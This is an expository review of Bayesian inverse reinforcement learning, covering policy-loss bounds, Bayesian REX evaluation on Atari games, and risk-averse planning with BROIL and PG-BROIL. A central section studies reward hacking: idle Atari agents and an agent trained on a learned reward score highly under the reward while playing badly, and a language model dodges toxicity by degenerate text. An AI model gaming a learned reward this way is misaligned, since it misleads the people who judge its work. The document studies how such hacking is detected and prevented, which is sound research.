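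No one seems to have published such a test for a reward posterior learned from demonstrations. The closest example is *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies the procedure to a statistical model of choices under uncertainty. The model's three main parameters passed when ranked one at a time, but two of them remained strongly correlated, and the data had barely narrowed their joint posterior. The paper stresses that an exact posterior can be just as wide, so this is not a calibration failure, and that no ranking test measures whether a posterior is narrow enough to be useful. Passing for each parameter separately also doesn't guarantee that the joint distribution is right. For rewards, ranking the total reward along a route as well as the reward of each cell would reveal some errors in the correlations.

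Someone with one set of real demonstrations may care more about whether the method works for those demonstrations than about its average performance over the prior. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) conditions the check on the observed data and tests this version on models including one with a neural network approximation. Like the original, it tests the computation and not the assumptions, so it could not detect that a real demonstrator doesn't follow the Boltzmann model.

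## Can sampled rewards tell whether a policy is safe to use?

Suppose a hospital robot has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before using it, the hospital would want to know how badly it might perform, judged by the demonstrator's reward function. Nobody can observe that function, but the hospital can sample many candidates for it from a reward posterior, compute the robot's expected return under each, and check how low the worst few per cent of those returns are.

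Brown and colleagues call this high-confidence policy evaluation for imitation learning. For a policy π, demonstrations D and an error rate δ, the task is to find a number L that satisfies

$$\Pr\left(V^{\pi}_{R^*} \ge L(\pi, D)\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

where the V on the left is the expected return of π under the demonstrator's true reward R*. With δ = 0.05, L is a 95% lower bound. When researchers evaluate policies in ordinary reinforcement learning, the recorded data contain the rewards, and they usually know which policy produced the data. In their workshop paper, Brown and Niekum note that neither is available here.

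### A bound on policy loss

An earlier paper, *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017), bounds the policy loss, which is the best possible return minus the policy's own. Potential shaping changes both returns by the same amount, so this part of the ambiguity about the reward cancels. Doubling the reward would still double the loss. Brown and Niekum therefore use rewards that are weighted sums of features, and scale the weights so that their absolute values sum to 1. The method has four steps:

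1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior with a version of PolicyWalk.
2. For each one, compute the best possible return and subtract the return of the policy under evaluation.
3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the k-th loss, where

$$k = \left\lceil N\alpha + z\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rceil$$

Here α is the quantile of interest, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 100 samples and α = 0.95, the simple estimate of the value at risk is the 95th smallest loss, but by chance it could be too low. The formula gives k = 99 instead. The formula comes from the binomial distribution of the number of samples below the true quantile. With fewer than 59 independent samples, even the largest loss would not give 95% confidence. The margin accounts only for sampling error, and it is somewhat too small for MCMC samples because they are correlated.

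Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight types of terrain. The true reward was known, so they could measure coverage directly by counting how often the bound was at least as high as the true loss. In the comparison below, the policy came from an older imitation algorithm, for which Syed and Schapire had derived a bound without assuming a prior or a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

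| Bound on the loss | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | How often it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99% VaR | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The older bound is uninformative here. With the weights scaled this way, the reward for the best and worst terrain differs by at most 1 per step, so no policy can lose more than 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. It would take 23,146 demonstrations to bring the older bound down to 0.94.

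The posterior bound is tighter because it relies on more assumptions, and it can fail when one of them is wrong. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, the bound remained accurate for values of β up to 10. At β = 50, where slips are interpreted as deliberate choices, it often fell below the true loss. Brown and Niekum also degraded optimal policies by changing the action in up to 64 of the 81 states. After one demonstration, only the 99% bound stayed reliable for the worst of these policies, but after nine demonstrations all the bounds held more than 95% of the time.

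In a driving simulator, the bound correctly ranked three policies after a single demonstration of safe driving. One policy stayed in the right lane and never crashed, one ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. The bounds on their losses were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, respectively. A worst-case bound, which puts all the weight on whichever feature differs most from the demonstration, ranked the safe driver last. The demonstrator had changed lanes at random, so staying in one lane counted as a large deviation.

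### One matrix-vector product per policy

Brown and Niekum's method needs a planner for every sample. Bayesian REX removes planning from the inference, and its linear rewards also make evaluation fast. A policy's expected return is wᵀΦ, as for a recorded trajectory, except that Φ is now the policy's expected feature sum. To estimate Φ, one runs the policy repeatedly (100 times in the Atari tests) and averages the feature sums. Multiplying a matrix W, which has one sampled weight vector per row, by this estimate gives the policy's expected return under each sampled reward.

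Take the earlier game with two features, enemies hit and minutes survived. Suppose the posterior samples are (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.96, −0.28), and a policy that plays the game hits 10 enemies and survives 5 minutes on average. Then

$$W\Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \\ 0.96 & -0.28 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 11 \\ 8.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

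An idle policy that hits nothing and survives for 30 minutes gets 24, 18 and −8.4 under the three sampled rewards. Its mean of 11.2 is higher than the playing policy's 9.7, but its lowest value is far worse, so a cautious evaluator would prefer the playing policy. Yet idling is better under two of the three rewards, so its low minimum means it might be very bad, not that it probably is.

With 9,750 samples and 64 features, the product takes 624,000 multiplications. Brown and colleagues sort the results and use the 5th percentile as the lower bound, without the extra margin for sampling error. The product gives returns but not policy loss, because the loss also depends on the best possible return under each sampled reward, which has to be computed with a planner.

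### Atari games

Brown and colleagues evaluated the idle policy and the four checkpoints from their ensemble and dropout tests, here called A to D. These are the results for Beam Rider:

| Policy | Mean prediction | 5th percentile | True score | Steps per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
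| Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

The idle policy has the highest mean because its games run until the emulator times out. Its predicted reward per step is about a nineteenth of D's, but it collects that reward for 34 times as many steps. Its 5th percentile is very low because some sampled rewards make idling slightly negative, which adds up to a large loss over 100,000 steps. In this case, ranking policies by the 5th percentile instead of the mean avoids choosing the idle policy.

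The results for Breakout are more mixed. The table includes an agent trained on the MAP reward and gives predictions before and after Brown and colleagues added two trajectories to the ranking. They placed one game by the MAP agent above the 12 original demonstrations and one idle game below them.

| Policy | True score | Mean, before | 5th percentile, before | Mean, after | 5th percentile, after |
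|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| MAP agent | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Before the additions, the idle policy had a higher bound than A, even though A scores some points. The best policy had by far the lowest bound. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because no demonstration scored more than 32, so the rankings couldn't rule out that breaking the upper layers of bricks is bad.

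In Seaquest, the bound failed completely until they added a ranked segment of idle play.

| Policy | True score | Mean, before | 5th percentile, before | Mean, after | 5th percentile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 339 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 827 | 53.6 | 24.1 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| C | 872 | 56.0 | 25.4 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| D | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Idle | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | −321.7 | −578.2 |

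Before the addition, the mean prediction per step was about 0.025 for both D and the idle policy. Doing nothing scored as highly as playing well under nearly every sampled reward, so a low quantile could reveal little disagreement.

### Do the bounds detect reward hacking?

Brown and colleagues present lower bounds as a potential way to detect reward hacking. Their main test, the idle policy, supports a narrower claim across the five games. In Enduro and Space Invaders, the idle policy had both the lowest bound and the lowest mean, so the mean would have been enough. The mean was misleading in the other three games. The lower bound fixed the ranking in Beam Rider, partly fixed it in Breakout and left it wrong in Seaquest.

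The added rankings corrected the bounds for Breakout and Seaquest, but someone first had to notice that idling was a problem and label it. The corrected bounds were then tested on the same policies that supplied the new trajectories. This is good evidence that a person can correct the posterior with one or two labels, but it doesn't show that the corrected bounds would detect a new exploit.

Another Beam Rider test comes closer to how reward hacking arises in practice, because it includes an agent trained on the learned reward. Each policy ran for exactly 2,000 steps.

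| Policy | Mean prediction | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true score | 36.7 | 19.5 | 2,135 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 68.1 | 38.1 | 649 |
| Dodging back and forth | 28.8 | 10.2 | 2 |

The dodging policy had learned to survive between the enemies' lines of fire, and the bound correctly ranked it last. But it came from an agent trained on an earlier version of the reward, so it wasn't exploiting the posterior being tested. The agent trained on the current reward scored less than a third as much as another policy, yet its bound was twice as high. Training on a learned reward favours behaviour that the reward overrates, and if most samples share the error, their 5th percentile will be too high as well.

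Game length confounds several of the successful rankings. In Enduro, the bounds correctly rank the checkpoints, the idle policy and two agents trained on learned rewards. Sorting them by average game length gives the same order, except that A and B tie. In Space Invaders, sorting by length also gives the right order, except that it swaps C and D.

Recordings of human play allow a cleaner test. One of the authors played each game in deliberately different ways. In Beam Rider, all four recordings lasted 1,000 steps, and the bounds ordered them correctly:

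| Style of play | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5.8 | 1,092 |
| Bad | 4.5 | 396 |
| Moving and shooting but trying to miss | 2.4 | 176 |
| Not shooting and seeking enemy fire | 0.8 | 0 |

The third style looks like real play, so the reward must depend on more than movement and firing. In Enduro, four recordings of equal length also ranked sensibly, with good driving first and ramming other cars last. But the good driver's bound was −113, while the idle policy's was −32. If both figures come from the same posterior, the good driver, a human who scored 177, looked riskier than the idle policy, which scored nothing. This may be because the human drove differently from the partly trained agents in the demonstrations.

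In Space Invaders, recording length affected the bounds. Over full recordings, hiding behind a shelter without shooting had a bound of 39.0, and the player who hid survived longer than the one who shot only some columns of aliens, which scored 315 points but had a bound of 25.9. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps, the three styles with the highest scores also had the highest bounds, but hiding still ranked above shooting at the shelters, which had scored 80 points.

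All these tests concern rankings, and none checks coverage, which is whether the 95% bounds hold 95% of the time. The predicted returns are in arbitrary units that depend on the learned features and the fixed length of the weight vector. In Seaquest, adding one ranking cut A's mean prediction from 24.3 to 0.5, although A's play stayed the same. A bound of 31.5 therefore can't be checked against a policy's score of 2,587, and its 95% confidence level remains untested.

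### What a valid bound requires

Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the chain mixes quickly and the preferences are accurate. The likelihood and the prior must also be right. If all these conditions hold, the bounds have correct coverage on average, even for a policy trained on rewards sampled from the posterior, because that policy depends only on data the posterior is already conditioned on.

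The condition on features is the hardest of these to check. Bayesian REX treats its frozen features as certain, so the bound doesn't account for anything they leave out. The scale of the features is also arbitrary, and it affects how low the bound is.

A bound also depends on the tail of the distribution, where approximations tend to be worst. Suppose a policy's return under the exact posterior is normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 5, so the correct 5th percentile is 1.8. An approximation with the right mean but half the standard deviation gives 5.9, and the exact probability of a return below 5.9 is 21%. If the same approximation were used for a bound with a claimed risk of 1%, the true risk would be 12%, so the error is proportionally larger for more cautious bounds. AVRIL's overconfidence would cause errors of this kind.

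Even with a good posterior, a good policy can have a low bound. On the random 8 × 8 grids, Bajgar and colleagues used ValueWalk's samples to compute the conditional value at risk of the policy that was optimal for the true reward. It did poorly because it did not avoid cells the demonstrator had never visited. The low bound for the Breakout agent that scored 401 is the same kind of false alarm. A low bound is better treated as a reason to find out more about what the policy does.

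### Deciding when to stop asking for demonstrations

That is how later work mostly uses these bounds. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a robot decide whether it has seen enough. They solve the problem of arbitrary units by dividing the policy loss by the loss of a random policy:

$$\text{normalised loss} = \frac{V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R}{V^*_R - V^{\text{random}}_R}$$

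If the best return is 10, a random policy earns 0 and the robot earns 8, the robot's normalised loss is 0.2. The robot computes this loss for every sampled reward and stops asking when an upper bound on the 95% value at risk falls below a threshold the user chose.

Trinh and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 in two environments with discrete states, a grid and a driving task, and two with continuous states. They scored each method by F1, which falls when the robot stops too early or fails to stop when it could. In the discrete environments, their method's F1 was close to the maximum of 1 at every threshold. Waiting until the policy stopped changing gave much lower scores. Checking the policy against held-out demonstrations was about as accurate overall as their method, but needed more demonstrations. For a threshold of 0.1, a guarantee of the older kind would require at least 1.6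 million demonstrations.

In a study with 11 people, the robot needed demonstrations in 22% of the grid's states, compared with 45% and 64% for the two alternatives. Participants also rated its policies higher, but the difference was not significant. About 14% of their demonstrations in the grid were suboptimal. In a separate simulation, the rate at which the robot wrongly declared that it had seen enough demonstrations stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

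These tests are better evidence for posterior bounds than the Atari rankings, because they compare the robot's decision with its true loss. But their conditions are also easier, since the robot is given the relevant features and β, and it reruns MCMC with a planner after each demonstration.

In their work on probably approximately correct policies, Bajgar and colleagues use the posterior to choose the demonstrations as well. They prove that if the learner always requests the most informative demonstration, its policy will meet the ε and δ criterion after a finite expected number of requests. Their upper bound on this number is extremely loose, at about 28 billion requests for 64 states, 4 actions, β = 2, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1. On 10 × 10 grids, a version that concentrates on states the policy often visits met the criterion with ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 requests, and its true regret had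 reached zero by then.

### Language models and intervals without a prior

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied a similar check to language models. They fit a Gaussian posterior over linear rewards on frozen text features, using pairs of completions, one from a model trained to be less toxic and one from the original model. The data arrived in five rounds. When they trained a language model on the mean reward after the first round, it avoided toxic words by repeating itself, drifting off topic and breaking off abruptly. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did, without these failures.

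The posterior was widest when training went wrong, which is encouraging. But Bou and colleagues did not compute a lower bound for any policy, so it's unclear whether one would have revealed the problem. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between a text's reward variance and its distance from the training data. With a linear reward and independent weights, the variance is a weighted sum of squared features, which grows with distance from the average text even under the prior. The correlation therefore comes mostly from the form of the model and doesn't show that the variance matches the size of the errors.

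A different approach drops the prior altogether. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, derive ordinary confidence intervals for policy values when the rewards are unobserved. They assume the soft demonstrator model of IQ-Learn and a known discount factor. All rewards that explain the same behaviour then differ only by potential shaping, written here as c(s) − γE[c(s')]. Summed along a trajectory with discounting, everything cancels except c at the starting state:

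$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[c(s_t) - \gamma c(s_{t+1})\big] = c(s_0)$$

Switching between these rewards changes the value of every policy that starts from the same states by the same amount, so the difference between two policies' values doesn't depend on which reward is true. The simplest of these rewards is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. If a demonstrator in a one-step problem chooses A 80% of the time and B 20%, the pseudo-rewards for A and B are −0.22 and −1.61. Always choosing A is worth 1.39 more than always choosing B, in units set by how random the demonstrator's choices are.

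Van der Laan and colleagues estimate the action and transition probabilities with flexible machine learning and correct for the resulting bias. Their intervals are valid in the limit of many trajectories, if the demonstrator takes every action in every state with at least some minimum probability. A hospital with thousands of recorded treatments might meet these conditions for some decisions. A posterior can still produce a bound from a dozen demonstrations, but that bound depends heavily on the prior.

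## How is a cautious policy computed from sampled rewards?

A lower bound can rule out a policy, but it doesn't supply a better one. A planner needs a single number to maximise, while sampling from the posterior gives each policy one expected return per sampled reward. Different ways of combining these returns can lead to different policies.

### Average, worst case or a blend

Suppose a posterior consists of four equally likely reward functions, R₁ to R₄, and a robot can reach its goal by a shortcut or a detour, or toss a coin before each trip to choose between them. The table gives the expected return of each policy. CVaR here is the average of the two lowest returns, and the blend is halfway between the mean and the CVaR.

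| Policy | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | R₄ | Mean | Worst | CVaR | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 10 | 8 | 6 | −4 | 5 | −4 | 1 | 3 |
| Detour | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Coin toss | 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.38 |

The short cut has the best average and the detour has the best worst case. The two criteria can be blended as λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR, where λ is the weight on the average (unrelated to the λ in AVRIL). If the robot has to pick one route, it should take the detour for λ below 0.2 and the short cut above that. At λ = 0.5, the coin toss scores higher than either route, because the short cut does badly under the one reward for which the detour does best.

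However, the coin toss reduces risk only over many trips. If R₄ is the true reward, half of the trips still return −4. The CVaR doesn't show this, because it reflects only uncertainty about the reward.

Planning for the worst case predates the blend. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer writes a reward for an environment without lava, and the robot treats that reward as evidence about what the designer wants. With risk-averse planning, the robot avoids lava in a new environment, even though nobody told it that lava is bad.

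Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that worst-case planning is generally hard to compute and may be too conservative. It also needs an arbitrary limit on the size of the rewards, because otherwise every policy's worst case is infinitely bad. With sampled rewards, the worst case is still arbitrary because it depends on how many samples are drawn, even when the evidence stays the same. If a policy's return has a normal distribution, the lowest of 100 samples is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 10,000 is about 3.9 below.

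The average also has a weakness, because it depends on the prior. Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others, even before any demonstration. They propose priors that avoid this bias, then plan with the average of the rewards that fit the behaviour.

### BROIL as a linear program

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) introduced BROIL, which finds the policy that maximizes a blend of mean and CVaR. The method needs samples from a reward posterior and an environment with a finite number of states and known transition probabilities.

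BROIL doesn't search over policies directly. It searches over state-action frequencies u(s,a), the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's expected return under a sampled reward Rᵢ is then a weighted sum of that reward, vᵢ = Σ u(s,a)Rᵢ(s,a), which is linear in u. The frequencies must be non-negative and consistent with the environment, so the visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other states:

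$$\sum_a u(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} p(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s,a)$$

Here p₀(s') is the probability of starting in s'. Without the CVaR term, maximising the average return under these constraints would be ordinary planning with the mean reward.

CVaR seems to require sorting the returns, and their order changes with the policy. BROIL avoids sorting by using a formula with an auxiliary variable σ:

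$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \max_\sigma \left[\sigma - \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max(0,\ \sigma - v_i)\right]$$

where N is the number of samples and 1 − α is the worst fraction, so α = 0.95 means the worst 5%. For the short cut above, with the worst half, σ = 0 gives −2, σ = 6 gives 1 and σ = 10 gives 0. The maximum is 1, which matches the table. The best σ is roughly the value at risk.

Each term max(0, σ − vᵢ) can then become a new variable zᵢ that must be at least 0 and at least σ − vᵢ. The whole problem is now linear:

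$$\max_{u,\sigma,z}\quad \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i v_i + (1-\lambda)\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_i z_i\right)$$

(The standard-form version in the paper's appendix mistakenly has a plus sign before the zᵢ term, which would let the objective grow without limit.) A standard solver finds u, and dividing each u(s,a) by the total for its state gives the policy's action probabilities.

Optimising value at risk instead would be NP-hard. CVaR is never higher than value at risk, so a policy with a good CVaR also has a good lower bound of the kind described in the previous section.

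Brown and colleagues solved the program for a grid of 3,600 states in 119 seconds on a laptop. They cite a method that took two hours on a grid of similar size, but it was for a different kind of CVaR, where the reward is known and the risk comes from chance events. The 119 seconds don't include sampling the rewards, which in their experiments still required planning for every sample.

### Measuring regret against the demonstrator

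BROIL can also replace each return with how much the policy's return exceeds the demonstrator's under the same reward. If the demonstrator took the detour, the detour scores 0 under all four rewards, and the short cut scores 9, 6, 2 and −9. The short cut then has a mean of 2 and a CVaR of −3.5, so it is worth taking only when λ is above 0.64, up from 0.2 with the original returns.

This version, called baseline regret, ignores uncertainty that affects both policies equally. For example, potential shaping cancels, as it does in the policy loss. But copying the demonstrator also has zero risk by definition, however poor the demonstrator is.

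Brown and colleagues tested both versions in small environments. In the first, a factory must decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive, especially for old machines. With 2,000 sampled rewards and α = 0.99, the policy for λ = 1 never replaced parts, while the policy for λ = 0 always replaced them in the oldest of the four states and sometimes in the middle two. Policies in between gave up a little average return for a much better CVaR. Randomising makes sense for a factory with many machines, since the chance events average out. However, the worst 1% consists of only 20 samples, so the policy may partly fit noise in those samples.

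The second test used a grid of white and red cells with unknown penalties. A single demonstration suggested that red was worse than white, but not by how much. The policy for the mean reward went through red cells. With baseline regret and λ = 0, the policy avoided all red cells. With plain returns and λ = 0, it still crossed one red cell on the way to the exit, because white cells also had large penalties under some sampled rewards, which made a long detour risky too.

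BROIL with baseline regret achieved better mean and CVaR than both a worst-case method and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which returns a point estimate. This result was nearly guaranteed because the test scored every policy under the same posterior that BROIL optimises against. Neither experiment compared the policies under a known true reward.

### The policy-gradient version

PG-BROIL, by Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removes the need for a small environment with known transition probabilities. It trains a policy network by policy gradient, a type of reinforcement learning that makes actions more likely if they turn out better than the policy's average. Each round has four steps:

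1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Compute the average return vᵢ of these trajectories under each sampled reward.
3. Find σ by trying each of the values vᵢ in the CVaR formula.
4. Update the network, weighting each action by

$$w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N A_i\left(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[v_i \le \sigma]\right)$$

where Aᵢ is the action's advantage under reward i, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average, and the last factor is 1 for the rewards in the worst fraction and 0 for the others.

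For the short cut with λ = 0.5, the two rewards with the lowest returns get weights of 0.375 each and the other two get 0.125 each. The algorithm then does ordinary reinforcement learning on the weighted average reward, except that the weights change whenever different rewards have the lowest returns. It can score each trajectory under every sampled reward, so it only needs to collect the same trajectories as it would for a single reward.

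Javed and colleagues first tested PG-BROIL with hand-written reward distributions. In one task, a robot could cross a grey region where the reward was slightly positive on average but had a 5% chance of being a penalty of 500. The robot went straight through the region when λ was high, partly avoided it at λ = 0.45, and went almost entirely around it when λ was low. But the policy for λ = 0 had a worse mean and CVaR than the one for λ = 0.2, so training had failed to find the most cautious policy. Javed and colleagues suspect this happened because the weights switch abruptly between 0 and 1. However, a smooth risk measure gave similar results, so the abrupt switch may not be the whole explanation.

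In the next tests, Bayesian REX inferred the posterior from a few preferences. It used three for TrashBot, which had to collect rubbish in a white area without entering the grey border. It used five for Reacher, a robot arm that had to reach a target, and none of these involved a region that sometimes lay in the arm's way during the test. GAIL and its risk-averse variant RAIL imitate the demonstrations, and PBRL optimises a point estimate of the reward.

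| Method | TrashBot: pieces collected | Steps in grey area | Reacher: steps at target | Steps in uncertain region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| PBRL | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Bayesian REX, mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The Reacher experiment shows caution more clearly. The sampled weights for the unfamiliar region ranged from −1 to +1 with a slightly positive average, so the policy optimized for the mean reward often entered the region. The PG-BROIL policy mostly avoided it and spent about as much time at the target.

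TrashBot's result is harder to interpret. Under the mean reward, being in the white area was worth about as much as collecting rubbish, so the robot had only a weak incentive to collect. The white area was bad under some of the sampled rewards, and PG-BROIL collected more rubbish to hedge against those. But if rubbish adds to the reward for being in the white area, a perfect optimiser of the mean reward would also have collected it. Part of the difference in rubbish collected probably comes from how easy each reward was to optimise. In another run, reported in the paper's appendix, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces but spent 2.0 steps in the grey area, so its safety advantage may also vary between runs.

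Javed and colleagues reduced the posterior to 20 samples, so with α = 0.95, the CVaR in TrashBot is the return under the single worst sample. At λ = 0.8, that sample has a weight of 0.24 and each of the other 19 has a weight of 0.04. The paper also reports TrashBot results for the λ that worked best, but someone without the true reward couldn't identify that λ.

In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while the other five methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7. PG-BROIL therefore works without a model of the environment. However, it used three hand-written features, such as whether the agent had landed a hit, so these tests don't show how it would perform with features learned from images.

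### One hundred grids scored under ValueWalk's posterior

In all these tests, the CVaR depends on how accurate the posterior's tail is. The QVIRL paper by Bajgar and colleagues tests this on the 100 random 8 × 8 grids described earlier. For each method, they used its posterior to derive one policy that maximises the mean return and another that maximises the CVaR of the worst 10%. They then scored every policy under the true reward and under ValueWalk's posterior. Scores are scaled so that, under each grid's true reward, a random policy gets 0 and the optimal policy gets 100. Scores under the posterior can exceed 100 because the sampled rewards differ from the true one.

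| Policy | True reward | Posterior mean | Posterior CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 ± 1.8 | 112.1 ± 2.8 | 59.9 ± 2.8 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 ± 1.3 | 107.7 ± 3.0 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 ± 2.1 | 106.4 ± 3.2 | 49.0 ± 3.9 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 ± 1.9 | 89.6 ± 3.3 | 49.7 ± 2.8 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 ± 4.8 | 5.4 ± 2.7 | −86.3 ± 3.4 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 ± 1.1 | 27.1 ± 1.4 | 14.0 ± 1.3 |
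| Optimal for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 ± 3.4 | −4.1 ± 4.5 |
| Random | 0 | 5.4 ± 1.4 | −17.1 ± 1.3 |

Even with ValueWalk's samples, optimising CVaR raised it by only 2.2 points, within the stated errors. The policy optimised for the mean reward was already fairly cautious. One likely reason is that a cell without evidence has a mean reward near the prior's −1, so entering it offers little expected benefit.

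QVIRL had more room to improve, since its first policy's CVaR was 13 points below ValueWalk's best, but its CVaR rose by only 0.7, well within the errors, while its average return fell by 16.8. QVIRL's cautious policy gave up return to protect against rewards that are not the main danger under ValueWalk's posterior. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that QVIRL represents the tail less accurately than the mean. Its 90% intervals for single cells were well calibrated, but a policy's worst returns depend on which cells have low rewards together and on how skewed those rewards are. Optimisation makes such errors worse because it selects a policy whose worst returns the approximation overestimates.

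AVRIL's 100-point improvement in CVaR doesn't show that its tail is accurate, because its first policy was worse than random on both true reward and CVaR, and almost any change would have helped. The paper states that optimising CVaR lowered the mean return for all methods, but AVRIL's rose from 5.4 to 27.1. Requiring a policy to do acceptably under many sampled rewards may have stopped it from exploiting errors in AVRIL's mean reward. The cautious AVRIL policy still scores far below both QVIRL policies.

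The policy that is optimal for the true reward has a CVaR of −4.1, far below the 49 to 62 of ValueWalk's and QVIRL's policies, because it doesn't avoid cells the demonstrator never visited. Suppose it stays forever in one such cell with a true reward of 2. With γ = 0.9, and ignoring random slips, its return is 20. The learner has only the prior for that cell, a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. Under that prior, the return from staying averages −10 overall and about −63 in the worst tenth of cases.

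### Does caution lead to inaction or copying?

Critics of cautious planning object that it favours whatever is already familiar. *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021) shows how this can happen with an ensemble of reward networks. Its method repeatedly samples N reward functions and improves the policy on the k under which it performs worst. If one action always gives the same reward, the networks all predict that reward, and the policy shifts towards that action when the rewards for other actions are uncertain. This is useful if the action is asking for help, but not if it is standing still. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a robot that maximizes expected reward minus variance takes very safe routes and earns much less while its reward estimates are still uncertain. Brown and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that never merges onto a busy highway.

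Some inaction comes from failed training rather than from the goal itself. In *Return Capping* (2025), a standard CVaR policy gradient learned an overly conservative strategy in a betting game, with a CVaR close to zero, although a better strategy existed. The reward in that game was known, and the risk came from chance.

Copying follows more directly from the mathematics. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has a correlation r with a known proxy reward on the states a reference policy visits. They prove that a new policy π beats the reference policy under the true reward by at least

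$$r\,x - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - x^2}$$

where x is π's average proxy reward, scaled so that the reference policy scores 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and χ² measures how differently the two policies visit states and actions. For x = 1 and χ² = 2, the bound is 0.46 if r = 0.9 but −0.37 if r = 0.5. A planner that maximises it would prefer the reference policy to this π whenever r is below 0.71. In states the reference policy never visits, the reward could be arbitrarily bad, so the cautious policy stays out of them altogether.

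A reward posterior can justify departing from the demonstrator's behavior. Javed and colleagues explain that baseline regret favors imitating the demonstrator where the reward weights are uncertain and improving on the demonstrator where they are well known. How a cautious policy behaves also depends on whether inaction is risky. In the machine example, the cautious policy acted more than the risk-neutral one.

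Recent methods keep the blend or represent uncertainty differently. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) combines the score from one reward model with the worst score across an ensemble. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses the penalty for moving away from the original model to derive how large a variance penalty should be. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), an agent minimises a risk measure, CVaR, over a set of plausible models and avoids a hazardous cell that appears only a few times in its data. An agent that applied the same rule to a single estimated model was unsafe while the hazard had few observations, because a risk measure can't protect against uncertainty that the model leaves out.

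*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spreads a policy's actions across the plausible rewards instead of being pessimistic. The paper trained a language model on mathematics problems with eight judges, of which six, three or one were correct in different runs. Spreading actions was more robust to the faulty judges than penalising disagreement. Trying several answers is harmless in mathematics, but a robot that spreads its actions would sometimes choose a dangerous one.

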